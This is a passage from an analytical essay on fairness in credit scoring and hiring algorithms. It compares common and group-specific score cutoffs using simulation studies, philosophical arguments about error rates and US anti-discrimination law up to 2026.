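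These figures are not quite consistent. For every 100 people in lower-income neighbourhoods, the lender gained 9.6 good borrowers and 1.8 defaulters. If one default cancels the profit from four good loans, that would add 2.4 units of profit, and nothing changed in the other neighbourhoods that could explain the reported loss. Perhaps Meursault and colleagues averaged the eight rounds differently for the two results, or perhaps one of the published numbers is wrong. The rise in good borrowers seems more likely to be wrong. About 86 per cent of the group repay, so closing a TPR gap of seven points, the size reported for the logistic model, would add about six good borrowers per 100 people. With 1.8 defaulters, that would produce a small loss, in line with the reported one. The effect on profit is small either way, but the 0.6 per cent figure is not precise.

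### Why closing the gap cost so little

A lender that maximises profit sets its cutoff where it roughly breaks even on an applicant, so applicants just below the cutoff are only slightly unprofitable. This lender loses an average of a quarter of a unit (0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25) on an applicant with a 75 per cent chance of repaying. The gap in TPR was only six or seven points, so the lender did not have to go far below the cutoff to close it.

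This works because the score for lower-income neighbourhoods, though weaker, still ranks people. If the score were uninformative, a lottery that approved the same 68.2 good borrowers per 100 people would also approve about 11 defaulters, instead of 4.1. The lender's profit on the group would fall from 52 units per 100 people to about 24.

The high repayment rate also limits the loss. Even under that lottery, the average loan would earn 0.86 − 4 × 0.14 = 0.30 units. In group B, where only half of the applicants would repay, this lender would lose an average of 1.5 units per loan. Reich's survey of household bills had a similarly high rate of payment, so neither study shows what separate cutoffs would cost where many applicants default and the score barely distinguishes them from those who repay. The loss in the Philadelphia study is also small because the lender spreads it over everyone's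 loans, and fewer than one borrower in five lives in a lower-income neighbourhood.

The four-to-one ratio is a simplification. Meursault and colleagues report that the ratio for credit cards is typically about six to one for people with good scores and about three to one for people with poor scores. They repeated the simulation with ratios of two, four and six. The cost of equal opportunity was much higher in the 2003 credit scores, but the two costs have different benchmarks and compare different groups, so the difference between them is little evidence of whether scores have improved.

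### A better model and separate cutoffs together

XGBoost predicted default better than logistic regression in both kinds of neighbourhood, but the Philadelphia Fed notes that it did not reduce the disparity between them. Using XGBoost did give the lender some profit to put towards closing the gap in true positive rates.

| Model and cutoffs | Simulated profit (highest = 1,000) | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
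| Logistic, common cutoff | Just under 990 | 7 points |
| XGBoost, common cutoff | 1,000 | Not closed |
| XGBoost, separate cutoffs | Just under 995 | About 0 |

A lender that moved from the first row to the last would close the gap and earn more. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2025), in *One threshold doesn't fit all*, the journal version of the study, also conclude that the gains from machine learning outweigh the cost of separate cutoffs.

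But the comparison depends on where the lender starts. One that already uses XGBoost, or would adopt it anyway, gives up about half a per cent of its profit to equalise TPRs, with no offsetting gain. The case for introducing both changes together is political. If a regulator asks for separate cutoffs when a lender adopts XGBoost, the new profits will more than cover the loss. Meursault and colleagues also tried moving the cutoff only a third or two-thirds of the way, for regulators who would accept narrowing the gap rather than closing it in order to reduce the loss.

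### Can a better model narrow the gap by itself?

In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) are more optimistic about what a better model can do. They used the files of a million households from a third credit bureau, Experian, to predict default between 2006 and 2016. Their model combined gradient-boosted trees with a neural network and used only information legally allowed in a credit score. They compared how their model and a widely used commercial score ranked people.

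| Group | AUC of commercial score, group and others | AUC of new model, group and others | Gap, commercial score | Gap, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by income | 0.735 and 0.867 | 0.855 and 0.908 | 0.132 | 0.053 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 and 0.865 | 0.881 and 0.913 | 0.041 | 0.032 |
| Living in mostly black or Hispanic postcodes | 0.802 and 0.864 | 0.881 and 0.910 | 0.062 | 0.029 |

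The new model improved predictions for every group, and most for low-income people. Albanesi and Vamossy attribute this to its better handling of poor data. By their definition, 93 per cent of people in the lowest fifth by income had thin credit files, compared with 39 per cent of everyone else. The commercial score worked noticeably worse for people with thin files or past defaults than for other people, whereas the new model worked almost as well for them as for others.

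The differences were large near common cutoffs. Among people with commercial scores between 601 and 660, which includes Fannie Mae's old minimum of 620, the new model would have moved 28 per cent up to "prime" and 38 per cent down to "subprime". About 7 per cent of those it moved up later defaulted, compared with 35 per cent of those it moved down, but lenders with a cutoff in this range were treating the two groups alike.

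Low-income people who did not default ranked about six percentiles higher under the new model than under the commercial score. The results for race were less clear. People in mostly black or Hispanic postcodes gained about one percentile on average relative to others. But in a smaller sample of people with mortgages, whose race was on record, black and Hispanic borrowers lost about one percentile.

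Blattner and Nelson concluded that better algorithms would do little for these groups because the problem lay in the data. Albanesi and Vamossy present their results as evidence against that view. Both studies find that the same facts in a file predict default in much the same way for every group, so neither gives a lender much reason to use a different formula for each group. They disagree about how much information a single formula can extract from a thin file.

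Differences between the samples may explain part of the disagreement. Albanesi and Vamossy included people already in default, who made up about 18 per cent of their data. Such people are easy to classify. In the records Meursault and colleagues used, 93 per cent of people already 90 days behind on an account were in default during the next two years, compared with 8.5 per cent of those who were up to date. A model that gave enough weight to current arrears would do well on a sample that includes them, especially among low-income people, 36 per cent of whom had a delinquency on file. A lender would benefit less from this accuracy, since it would refuse most people in default anyway.

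The studies also compared their models with different benchmarks. Blattner and Nelson's machine-learning models were about as accurate as the commercial score, so there was little improvement to divide between groups. Albanesi and Vamossy retrained their model every quarter and compared it with a commercial product whose makers may have had to sacrifice some accuracy to make it easy to explain. Their results may partly reflect the frequent retraining.

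Meursault and colleagues ran the cleanest test for a lender, because they removed people already in default and gave both of their models the same records. The better model helped both groups but left the gap between them in place. A better algorithm is therefore worth having, but there is only weak evidence that it would narrow the gap among people a lender might accept. Albanesi and Vamossy did not simulate a cutoff, and a smaller gap in AUC does not guarantee a smaller gap in TPR.

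### Grouping people by how much is in their file

Most of these studies define groups by race, income or neighbourhood, which are only indirect signs that a score will be uninformative. A lender could instead group applicants by how complete their records are. Ying (2026), in *Making AI Credit Decisions Fairer Without Sacrificing Performance*, describes a study with Haokun Du that grouped 1.53 million loan applications this way. Four kinds of machine-learning model all predicted less accurately for people with sparse financial histories, by up to 20 per cent on some measures.

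Ying and Du then gave each group its own cutoff under three policies. The policy that aimed to equalise performance between the groups removed nearly all of the gap and earned the lender more than the other two. The policy that balanced equality against overall performance removed about 49 per cent of the gap, and the one that put performance first removed 31 per cent.

A requirement to equalise can never raise a lender's profit above what it would earn by choosing cutoffs purely for profit, because such a lender could already choose the equalising cutoffs if they earned the most. The two less profitable policies gave weight to predictive performance, which is not the same as profit, so the comparison with them does not show that equalising costs a lender nothing. The result suggests that some lenders' current cutoffs are too strict for people with sparse files, and that these lenders could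 approve more of these applicants without losing money. The gaps in the study are in general measures of predictive performance, so we cannot compare them directly with the TPR gap between neighbourhoods.

### What a simulated loan leaves out

The lender in the Philadelphia study was simulated and made no actual loans. Meursault and colleagues treated everyone in their records as an applicant and used repayment of existing debts as a proxy for repayment of a new loan. The two can differ widely. In the 2003 credit scores, default on a new loan was much rarer than default on any account. A new loan also adds to a person's debts and might cause a default that the old records could not show. The records combine the customers of many lenders, and a single lender's applicants could be quite different.

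The lender in these simulations can only approve or reject applicants. A real lender can also charge riskier borrowers a higher interest rate, which could make lending to people just below the old cutoff profitable. But higher rates would reduce the benefit to borrowers and might make default more likely. Meursault and colleagues acknowledge that someone approved on much harsher terms may be no better off. Blattner and Nelson also leave prices out of their model, so their eight-point rise in approvals does not show what the new mortgages would have cost.

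Borrowers in the simulations do not react to changes in the cutoffs. If lenders announced a lower cutoff for some neighbourhoods, more people there would probably apply, and these new applicants might be better or worse risks than the people already in the records.

Over time, lending also changes credit files. Blattner and Nelson describe a trap in which people whom lenders refuse cannot build a credit history, so their scores stay noisy and lenders keep refusing them. A lower cutoff could help some people out of the trap, because each loan they repay would make their file more informative. It could also hurt those who default, because a past default lowers their score and makes it less informative. None of the studies estimates the net effect.

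The people lenders know least about are mostly missing from the results. Albanesi and Vamossy cite an estimate by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, that 11 per cent of consumers have no credit score and that these people are disproportionately young, low-income and from minorities. Meursault and colleagues also dropped people whose files appeared only intermittently. Lowering the cutoff changes nothing for someone without a score, and the lender must either find other information or decide without any.

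## The arguments for a common cutoff and for separate ones

The half a per cent of profit that lenders lose by using separate cutoffs is too small to settle whether they should use them. That depends on whether separate cutoffs are fair. Most arguments on either side start from cases where the score works about equally well for everyone, and some change a good deal when it does not. The test case is again the lender with two groups of 1,000 applicants, A and B, where half of each group would repay. Members of A score 0.8 or 0.2, everyone in B scores 0.5, and the lender breaks even on an applicant with a 60 per cent chance of repaying.

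### Equal risk, equal treatment

Suppose a lender gains g when a borrower repays and loses l when a borrower defaults. A loan to someone with a probability p of repaying is worth pg − (1 − p)l on average, which is positive when

p > l ÷ (g + l)

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for a common cutoff because the break-even condition for a loan does not depend on the applicant's group. If gains and losses are the same for everyone and the score is the best available estimate of the chance of repaying, a single cutoff at the break-even point gives the best decision about each person. It also gives the same decision for any two people with the same estimated chance. With separate cutoffs, the lender may refuse a member of one group while accepting a member of the other with a lower estimated chance of repaying, and it would do better to swap them.

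Corbett-Davies and Goel extend the argument to group welfare. Borrowers get much of the benefit of their loans and suffer much of the harm of their defaults, and the spillovers mostly reach their neighbours. If benefits and harms stay within communities and are about the same from person to person, the cutoff that is best overall is also best for each group.

The paper's example is detention before trial in Broward County, Florida, the source of the COMPAS data. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, judges should detain anyone with at least a 25 per cent chance of committing one. To detain harmless people at the same rate in both groups, judges would have to lower the cutoff to 17 per cent for white defendants and raise it to 31 per cent for black defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, as the rest of its argument makes clear.) White defendants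 with a risk between 17 and 25 per cent would then go to jail for too little reason. Black defendants with a risk between 25 and 31 per cent would be released, and black communities would suffer more violent crime if the victims mostly live in the same communities as the defendants. Both groups would therefore be better off with the common cutoff.

This argument is about estimated probabilities, not raw scores. In the same data, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who used one cutoff on the COMPAS score would therefore detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. To apply the same risk threshold to everyone, the judge would need a different cutoff for each sex, or a new score that took sex into account.

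Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that a common cutoff is sometimes wrong even with the best estimates. Detaining a single parent may harm society more than detaining someone without children. A cautious decision-maker may consider an estimate's uncertainty as well as its value. A lender with too little money to lend to every good applicant may decide to put one group first, and a university may value a diverse class because it benefits all the students.

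Critics can accept all of this and still object to who is harmed by the lender's ignorance. Two applicants with a score of 0.5 look alike to the lender, but one may be certain to repay and the other certain to default. If the score is weak for one group, that group's good borrowers suffer far more than their share of the mistakes. At the common cutoff of 0.6, the lender refuses 100 good borrowers in A and 500 in B. The good borrowers in B did not cause the gaps in the lender's information, and many could not fill them.

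When the score is uninformative for group B, equal treatment for equal risk loses most of its appeal as a principle about individuals. A lender with a common cutoff still follows it, since everyone in B has the same estimated risk and gets the same answer. But that answer depends only on whether B's base rate is above or below the cutoff, so the lender is judging each person by the group's average. The efficiency argument for a common cutoff remains as strong as ever, because loans to B lose money on average and, if the number of loans is fixed, displace loans to better prospects in A.

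### What a gap in true positive rates can prove

When a lender refuses one group's good borrowers more often than another's, the gap alone is poor evidence that it holds that group to a stricter standard, because of a problem that economists and statisticians call infra-marginality.

Marginal applicants are those near the cutoff, whom the lender only just accepts or refuses. A stricter standard for one group affects these applicants. If a lender requires an 80 per cent chance of repaying from one group and 60 per cent from another, it treats people between those two figures differently depending on their group. The TPR, FPR and PPV are averages that include many people far from the cutoff. They depend on how risk is distributed across the whole group as well as on the cutoff, so groups with different base rates or unequally informative scores will usually have different error rates at the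 same cutoff.

An auditor who looks only at true positive rates can wrongly accuse a lender of holding two groups to different standards, or wrongly clear a lender that does. In Reich's example, a common cutoff of 1 gave true positive rates of 29 per cent for group H and 9 per cent for group L. Cutoffs of 1 for H and 0.33 for L made the rates equal, but the lender then accepted members of L whom it would have refused had they belonged to H.

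Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated defendants' risk of violent reoffending from the COMPAS data. The false positive rate was much higher for black defendants than for white ones. This rate is the share of harmless defendants whom a judge would detain, which is one minus the TPR if release counts as acceptance. Yet the estimates were no less informative about black defendants, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.75 for white defendants.

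They then deliberately made the estimates for black defendants worse by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving everyone in the merged group its average risk. This pulled the estimates towards the average for black defendants, which was below the cutoff of 25 per cent, so fewer people, harmless or dangerous, were above it. The two groups' rates matched once the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. By then, which black defendants remained above the cutoff depended largely on luck rather than on how dangerous they were.

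Error rates can also change when the mix of people being judged changes. Suppose prosecutors start charging many more black people with minor drug offences, and judges release these new defendants before trial because they are unlikely to be violent. The share of harmless black defendants who are detained falls, although no one has gained and many more people face charges.

A gap in true positive rates can still be important. Hardt and colleagues wrote that neither passing nor failing their test settles whether a score is fair, but that a gap is a reason to look more closely. A gap can also matter because of its effects on people, whatever its cause. If good borrowers in poorer neighbourhoods find it harder to get a loan, fewer of them can buy a home or start a business, even if every lender applied a single standard. A government can try to widen access to credit without first showing that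 lenders are biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that policymakers may try to reduce differences between groups, but they object to calling a score unfair because it accurately records those differences.

In the example with groups A and B, the base rates are equal and the scores are calibrated, so the 80-point gap shows that the lender's information about the two groups differs. The gap is not evidence of a biased cutoff, because the lender used 0.6 for everyone.

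The auditor should then ask why the lender knows so little about B. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores people on neighbourhood alone, and they regard it as discriminating because it gives up profitable loans to exclude people. A common cutoff is therefore reassuring only if the score makes good use of the information the lender has.

### Whether error rates matter in themselves

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* introduces the philosophical debate with the natural hope that an algorithm could satisfy every statistical criterion of fairness. The impossibility results described earlier rule that out, so it matters which criteria fairness requires. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that fairness does not require equal false positive rates. In his main examples, a false positive is a harmless defendant who is detained or a suitable person who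 is left out of a caving trip. Both are qualified people who were refused, so his false positive rate is one minus the TPR, and his argument applies directly to equal opportunity.

Long imagines a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course, with 30 students in each. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and the teacher makes some mistakes.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
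| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that get a B | 10 | 20 |
| Papers that get a B but deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A-quality papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A-quality paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in Section 1. Long thinks the complaint is mistaken. A B from this teacher has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong in either section, so Filbert ran the same risk that he would have run in Section 1. The teacher made an error, but not one that was unfair to Section 2. Long generalises the example into an argument with three premises:

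1. A higher error rate in your group gives you no reason to wish you belonged to another group.
2. If a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to wish they belonged to another group, nobody can complain that the difference makes the procedure unfair to them.
3. If nobody can make that complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

He also argues that equalising error rates would sometimes be absurd. The teacher would have to raise grades in Section 2, or lower them in Section 1, just because Section 2 had written fewer good papers. Or suppose a programme used COMPAS to identify people at high risk of rearrest and give them money. Police rearrested a larger share of black defendants, so to equalise false positive rates, the programme would have to set a higher risk cutoff for black applicants than for white ones.

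In this case a false positive is someone who gets the money without being at risk, but equalising TPRs would have a similar effect. At the cutoff that ProPublica used, 72 per cent of black reoffenders and 52 per cent of white ones had a high-risk label. To equalise these rates, the programme would have to make the money harder for black people to get or easier for white people to get. A defender of equal opportunity could reply that white people at high risk have a worse chance of getting the money than black people at high risk, and that this is one consideration among several.

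Long thinks equal error rates seem fair because we confuse them with a fair lottery. If the leader of the caving trip knew who was suitable but had too few places, a lottery that gave suitable men and suitable women the same odds would be fair. But a leader who has only estimates of suitability would have to treat some equally promising men and women differently to equalise those odds.

The best reply is that a student who has written an A-quality paper cares about the chance that it will get a B, whereas Long's 20 per cent is the chance that a paper given a B deserved an A. Some philosophers therefore defend equal error rates as a requirement that a procedure give equally qualified people the same chance of error, not that the error rates in its actual results be equal.

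On this view, Filbert's case depends on why the rates were 10 and 40 per cent. If all A-quality papers were alike and the teacher ignored sections, each would have the same chance of a B, and the rates would differ only by luck. The rates could differ systematically if the A-quality papers in Section 2 were closer to the borderline, but Filbert would still gain nothing by moving to Section 1, because his paper would be just as good. If, however, the teacher gives doubtful papers from Section 2 a B because most papers there deserve one, the same paper would have had a better chance of an A in Section 1, and Filbert has a reason to wish he had been there. Best predictions work similarly in Reich's model, where two people of equal ability can expect different scores if their groups have different averages.

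Long's first premise is least plausible when the score is uninformative for one group. At the common cutoff, a good borrower in A has an 80 per cent chance of a loan and a good borrower in B has none. If the lender would have known as much about the borrower from B as it knows about members of A had that borrower belonged to A, the borrower has an excellent reason to wish to belong to A. Even the kind of error that Long counts is more common in B, where 50 per cent of the people the lender refuses would have repaid, compared with 20 per cent in A.

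Long could agree that members of B have a complaint. He does not think calibration is enough for fairness, and he accepts that people can object to a procedure that exposes them to more risk of error than necessary. He would add that their complaint is about poor prediction, so the lender should respond by getting better information. The lottery for B supports him, because it equalises the TPRs without helping the lender predict who in B will repay. But if better information is unavailable, the lender must either use a lottery or give everyone in B the same answer. If that answer is a refusal, B's good borrowers have reason to prefer the lottery.

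Rejecting equal error rates as a test of fairness does not make calibration the only test. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias.

Long accepts that error rates can also matter indirectly. Each wrongful detention may do more damage in a community that already has many of them, and outsiders may draw harmful conclusions about a group from its error rate. Both effects make a mistake more harmful in one group than in another, so weighing harms against benefits, which usually supports a common cutoff, can justify separate ones.

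### Who should bear the cost of uncertainty

Hardt and colleagues defend separate cutoffs by arguing that they shift the burden of uncertainty from good borrowers, who can do little about it, to the lender, which can invest in better predictions.

Hardt and colleagues worry especially about small groups, because a lender that cares only about profit may not think it worthwhile to learn how to judge them. Equalised odds would make even a tiny group worth the effort, because a score that predicts poorly for that group would worsen the lender's decisions about everybody. But they also advise decision-makers to use their method only when investing in better data is no longer possible. A lender that followed this advice would get no incentive from the method, because it would already have finished investing. The incentive works only if the lender expects the rule to apply whether or not it invests.

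Fu, Aseri and colleagues, in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, reach the opposite conclusion using a model in which a firm chooses how much effort to put into prediction. If it makes no effort, the scores of qualified and unqualified applicants are both spread evenly from 0 to 1. Effort shifts the two ranges apart by a distance d, so that unqualified applicants score between 0 and 1 − d and qualified applicants between d and 1. The same effort produces a larger d in the group that is easier to predict. They support this assumption with 3,776 loan applications from Prosper, a crowdfunding platform, for which the best of several models correctly classified 73 per cent of men and 65 per cent of women.

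Suppose d is 0.4 in the well-predicted group and 0.2 in the other. At a common cutoff of 0.6, the firm accepts 67 per cent of the qualified applicants in the well-predicted group and none of the unqualified ones. In the poorly predicted group, it accepts 50 per cent of the qualified and 25 per cent of the unqualified. To raise this group's TPR to 67 per cent, the firm has to lower the group's cutoff to 0.47, which also raises the FPR to 42 per cent.

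If the firm improves its predictions so that it can safely accept more of the well-predicted group, equal opportunity requires it to raise the other group's TPR as well, which brings in more unqualified applicants. The improvement is therefore worth less to the firm than under a common cutoff. Fu and colleagues prove that the firm puts no more effort into improving its predictions under equal opportunity than under a common cutoff, and typically less.

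Equal opportunity then helps qualified people in the poorly predicted group by lowering their cutoff, but the drop in effort makes them harder to recognise. The table shows two cases of the model. In both, base rates are equal, and d grows half as fast with effort in the poorly predicted group as in the well-predicted group, where d equals effort s. Effort costs 1.25s ÷ (1 − s). The loss ratio is what the firm would lose by accepting all of a group's unqualified applicants, divided by what it would gain by accepting all the qualified ones.

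| Loss ratio | Rule | Effort | TPR, well-predicted group | TPR, poorly predicted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Common cutoff | 0.43 | 76% | 55% |
| 1.05 | Equal opportunity | 0.39 | 65% | 65% |
| 1.2 | Common cutoff | 0.35 | 53% | 42% |
| 1.2 | Equal opportunity | 0.24 | 31% | 31% |

When the loss ratio is 1.05, equal opportunity helps the poorly predicted group and hurts the other. When the ratio is 1.2, the firm cuts its effort by about a third, and qualified people in both groups have a worse chance than before.

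The model's conclusion differs from that of Hardt and colleagues mainly because, in the model, a single effort serves both groups. This fits a lender deciding how many engineers to hire, but not one that could buy rental records for people with thin credit files.

In the riskier case, starting from the position under the common cutoff, a small improvement in predictions for the poorly predicted group alone would be worth about 6 per cent more to the firm under equal opportunity than under the common cutoff. With the TPR fixed, the whole improvement would go into accepting fewer unqualified applicants, each of whom costs the firm more than a qualified one earns it. The effect was much larger in the earlier loan example, where the first improvement in B's score was worth nothing to the lender under a common cutoff and 138 units under equal opportunity.

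Fu and colleagues also assume that accepting everyone in either group would lose money. This was not true in the Philadelphia study, where so many people repaid that even the average loan in a lower-income neighbourhood would have been profitable. Fu and colleagues' warning applies better to markets with many defaults.

The model's common cutoff also differs from the one that Corbett-Davies and Goel defend, because it applies to raw scores that mean different things in the two groups. In the example with separations of 0.4 and 0.2, suppose half of each group is qualified. An applicant who scores 0.7 is certain to be qualified in the well-predicted group but has only an even chance in the other. A firm that required the same probability of being qualified from everyone would set the poorly predicted group's cutoff at 0.8, and that group's TPR would be 25 per cent instead of the 50 per cent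 it has under the common cutoff. So the model's common cutoff already helps the poorly predicted group, at the firm's expense.

Fu and colleagues find that effort still falls when firms compete, when the groups differ in size, and when accepting more people now improves predictions later. But in those versions too, a single level of effort applies to both groups. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Hardt and colleagues tested how real firms respond.

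If the score is uninformative for one group, which argument is stronger depends on whether the lender can get the missing information at a reasonable price. If it can buy useful facts about B, equal opportunity may give it a strong reason to do so when a common cutoff gives it none. If no effort could separate B's good borrowers from its bad ones, a lender bound by equal opportunity can limit its losses only by accepting fewer people from both groups or by leaving the market. The rule then makes learning about A less profitable, and some of A's good borrowers lose their loans.

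### When the people accepted go on to fail

Being accepted for a loan can harm someone who later defaults. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) study how a lender's cutoffs affect a group's later credit scores. In their model, repaying a loan raises the borrower's score, defaulting lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged on average.

Suppose a default lowers a borrower's score by 1.5 times as much as repayment raises it. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repaying is above 60 per cent. Liu and colleagues assume that lenders are stricter than this, because a lender can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. A lender that breaks even at 80 per cent refuses people whose chance of repaying is between 60 and 80 per cent, even though loans would raise their scores on average.

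As the lender lowers a group's cutoff from 80 per cent, the group's average score improves at first, with the largest gain at 60 per cent. Below that the gain shrinks, and the group may eventually do worse than it did under the lender's preferred cutoff, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. If the lender lowers the cutoff further still, the group's average may end up lower than before any lending, which they call active harm. They prove that equal opportunity can produce any of these results. The danger of lending too much is greatest for a small group, because the lender chooses a target TPR that suits the larger group and makes nearly all of the adjustment in the smaller one.

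Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group when that group has a few excellent prospects and many very poor ones. Suppose 30 people in a group of 100 score 0.9 and the other 70 score 0.1. At a cutoff of 0.8, the lender accepts 30 people, including 27 of the group's 34 good borrowers, for a TPR of 79 per cent. In the loan table at the start, the same cutoff accepted 50 people out of 100 but gave a TPR of 70 per cent. To equalise the rates, the lender would have to lend less to the group that already got fewer loans, or more to the other one.

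A credit score is a narrow measure of well-being because it leaves out the home or business that a loan pays for. People who never get a loan may also never build the credit record they need to qualify for one. Liu and colleagues show how to include the effect of being refused a loan in their model, but their main results assume that this effect is zero.

They also find that fairness rules are less likely to do harm when the lender systematically underestimates a group, because it is already lending that group too little. That finding does not apply directly to an uninformative score, because a lender that gives everyone in B a score of 0.5 underrates the good borrowers but overrates the bad ones.

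When the score is uninformative, every loan in effect goes to an average member of the group, so the first loan does as much good or harm as the last. Lending then raises the group's average score only if its base rate is above the rate at which borrowers break even. In B, 50 per cent would repay, which is below the break-even rate of 60 per cent. The lottery's 800 loans would add 400 points to the scores of those who repaid and take 600 from those who defaulted, so B's average would fall by 0.2 points. In the lower-income neighbourhoods of the Philadelphia study, where 86 per cent of people repaid, even loans by lottery would raise the average borrower's score by 0.65 points.

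Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could choose the cutoff that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score, within a limit on lost profit, instead of trying to equalise rates. For group B, that would mean making no loans until the lender could tell which applicants were likely to repay. This would deny loans to the 400 people who would have repaid one from the lottery, and they might reasonably object.

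## What the law allows

American law prohibits most separate cutoffs when the groups are races or sexes. It is more permissive about collecting better data, provided that the decision-maker doesn't single out one race or sex to supply them. European Union law has some exceptions for helping disadvantaged groups, but it restricts the use of the personal data needed to apply separate cutoffs.

### Unequal treatment and unequal results

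American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a legally protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Separate cutoffs for men and women are a clear example, even if the aim is to help the group with the lower cutoff. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when that rule disproportionately excludes a protected group and lacks an adequate justification. A common cutoff on a score that is weak for one group may fall into this category.

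The second idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case that FindLaw summarises. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test for certain jobs at a power plant. These requirements disproportionately excluded black workers and were unrelated to job performance. The court held them unlawful without requiring proof that the company meant to discriminate.

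An employment claim now has three steps, according to the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. The worker first shows that a practice has a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have met its legitimate needs with less impact. A test that predicts better for the excluded group could be such an alternative, so employers have a legal reason to look for one.

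The usual statistics compare acceptance rates rather than true positive rates. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat an acceptance rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Cutoffs that satisfy equal opportunity can fail that check. In Reich's example, cutoffs of 1 for group H and 0.33 for group L gave both groups a TPR of 29 per cent, but the lender accepted 16 per cent of H and 9 per cent of L, so L's acceptance rate was less than three-fifths of H's.

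### The ban on separate cutoffs in hiring

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 makes it unlawful for an employer to "use different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (Title 42 of the U.S. Code, 2011). It also bars employers from adjusting the scores or otherwise altering the results on those grounds. A lottery that applied only to members of one race would therefore be no safer legally than a lower cutoff for that race.

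*The Civil Rights Act of 1991*, a law-journal review of the statute, describes the target as "race norming". In the 1980s many state employment offices gave job seekers a federal aptitude test and reported each person's rank among test-takers of the same racial group. An employer who then set a common cutoff on those ranks was in effect using separate cutoffs on the original scores. In Reich's example, taking the top 16 per cent of each group requires cutoffs of 1 for H and 0 for L. This overshoots equal opportunity, with true positive rates of 29 per cent for H and 45 per cent for L.

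In 1989 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, recommended keeping some form of score adjustment. It reasoned that an imperfect test wrongly screened out able minority workers more often than able white workers, which is very close to the argument for equal opportunity. Congress banned the adjustments in 1991, with no exception for tests that predict poorly for one group.

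The ban does not mention age, disability or education, so it does not by itself stop an employer from setting different cutoffs for people with and without a degree. It is unclear whether a score that software computes from a CV counts as a "test". An employer would gain little from arguing that it does not, because the next paragraph of the statute generally prohibits employment practices in which race or sex was a motivating factor.

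A common cutoff can still be unlawful. The Federalist Society's *The U.S. Department of Education and Two Court Decisions Probe the Limits* describes *Lanning*, a case about a fitness test for transit police, in which the court held that a cutoff with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully. Some serving officers had failed the test but still earned commendations and good appraisals, which suggested that its cutoff did not measure those minimum qualifications.

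An employer in that position can lower the cutoff for everyone, but this may not narrow the gap. In Reich's example, lowering the common cutoff from 1 to 0 widened the TPR gap from 20.6 points to 29.9. Replacing the test with a more informative one is better, if such a test exists. The Supreme Court did not rule this out in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It ruled against a city that threw out a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results, but said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

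Universities are no freer than employers to set cutoffs by race. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements the Act through Regulation B. Under that regulation's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, with narrow exceptions. Separate cutoffs for racial groups are therefore unlawful in ordinary lending.

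Most lenders would not have the data to set separate cutoffs. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Overview of Special Purpose Credit Programs Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that Regulation B generally stops lenders from collecting information about race or sex, so that they cannot use it to discriminate. The same rule makes it hard for a lender to discover that its score predicts poorly for one race. Blattner and Nelson had to use names and addresses to estimate who belonged to a minority.

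The rules on age are looser, but they distinguish between using age to predict repayment better and using it to lower the standard for some applicants. A lender may build one scorecard for applicants in their twenties and another for everyone else, each using the facts that best predict repayment in that age range. But a programme that offers better terms to people under some age below 62 needs a special exemption. Applicants aged 62 or over may get favourable treatment without one, and a scoring system may never count their age against them.

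### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and rules that include such liability (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement*, 2026). In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

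Workers can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. However, they can expect little help from federal agencies.

Credit law changed more, because the doctrine had a weaker legal basis there. Regulation B had recognised an "effects test" since the 1970s, but the statute never mentions one. The CFPB removed the test in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), and declared that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the government's auditor.

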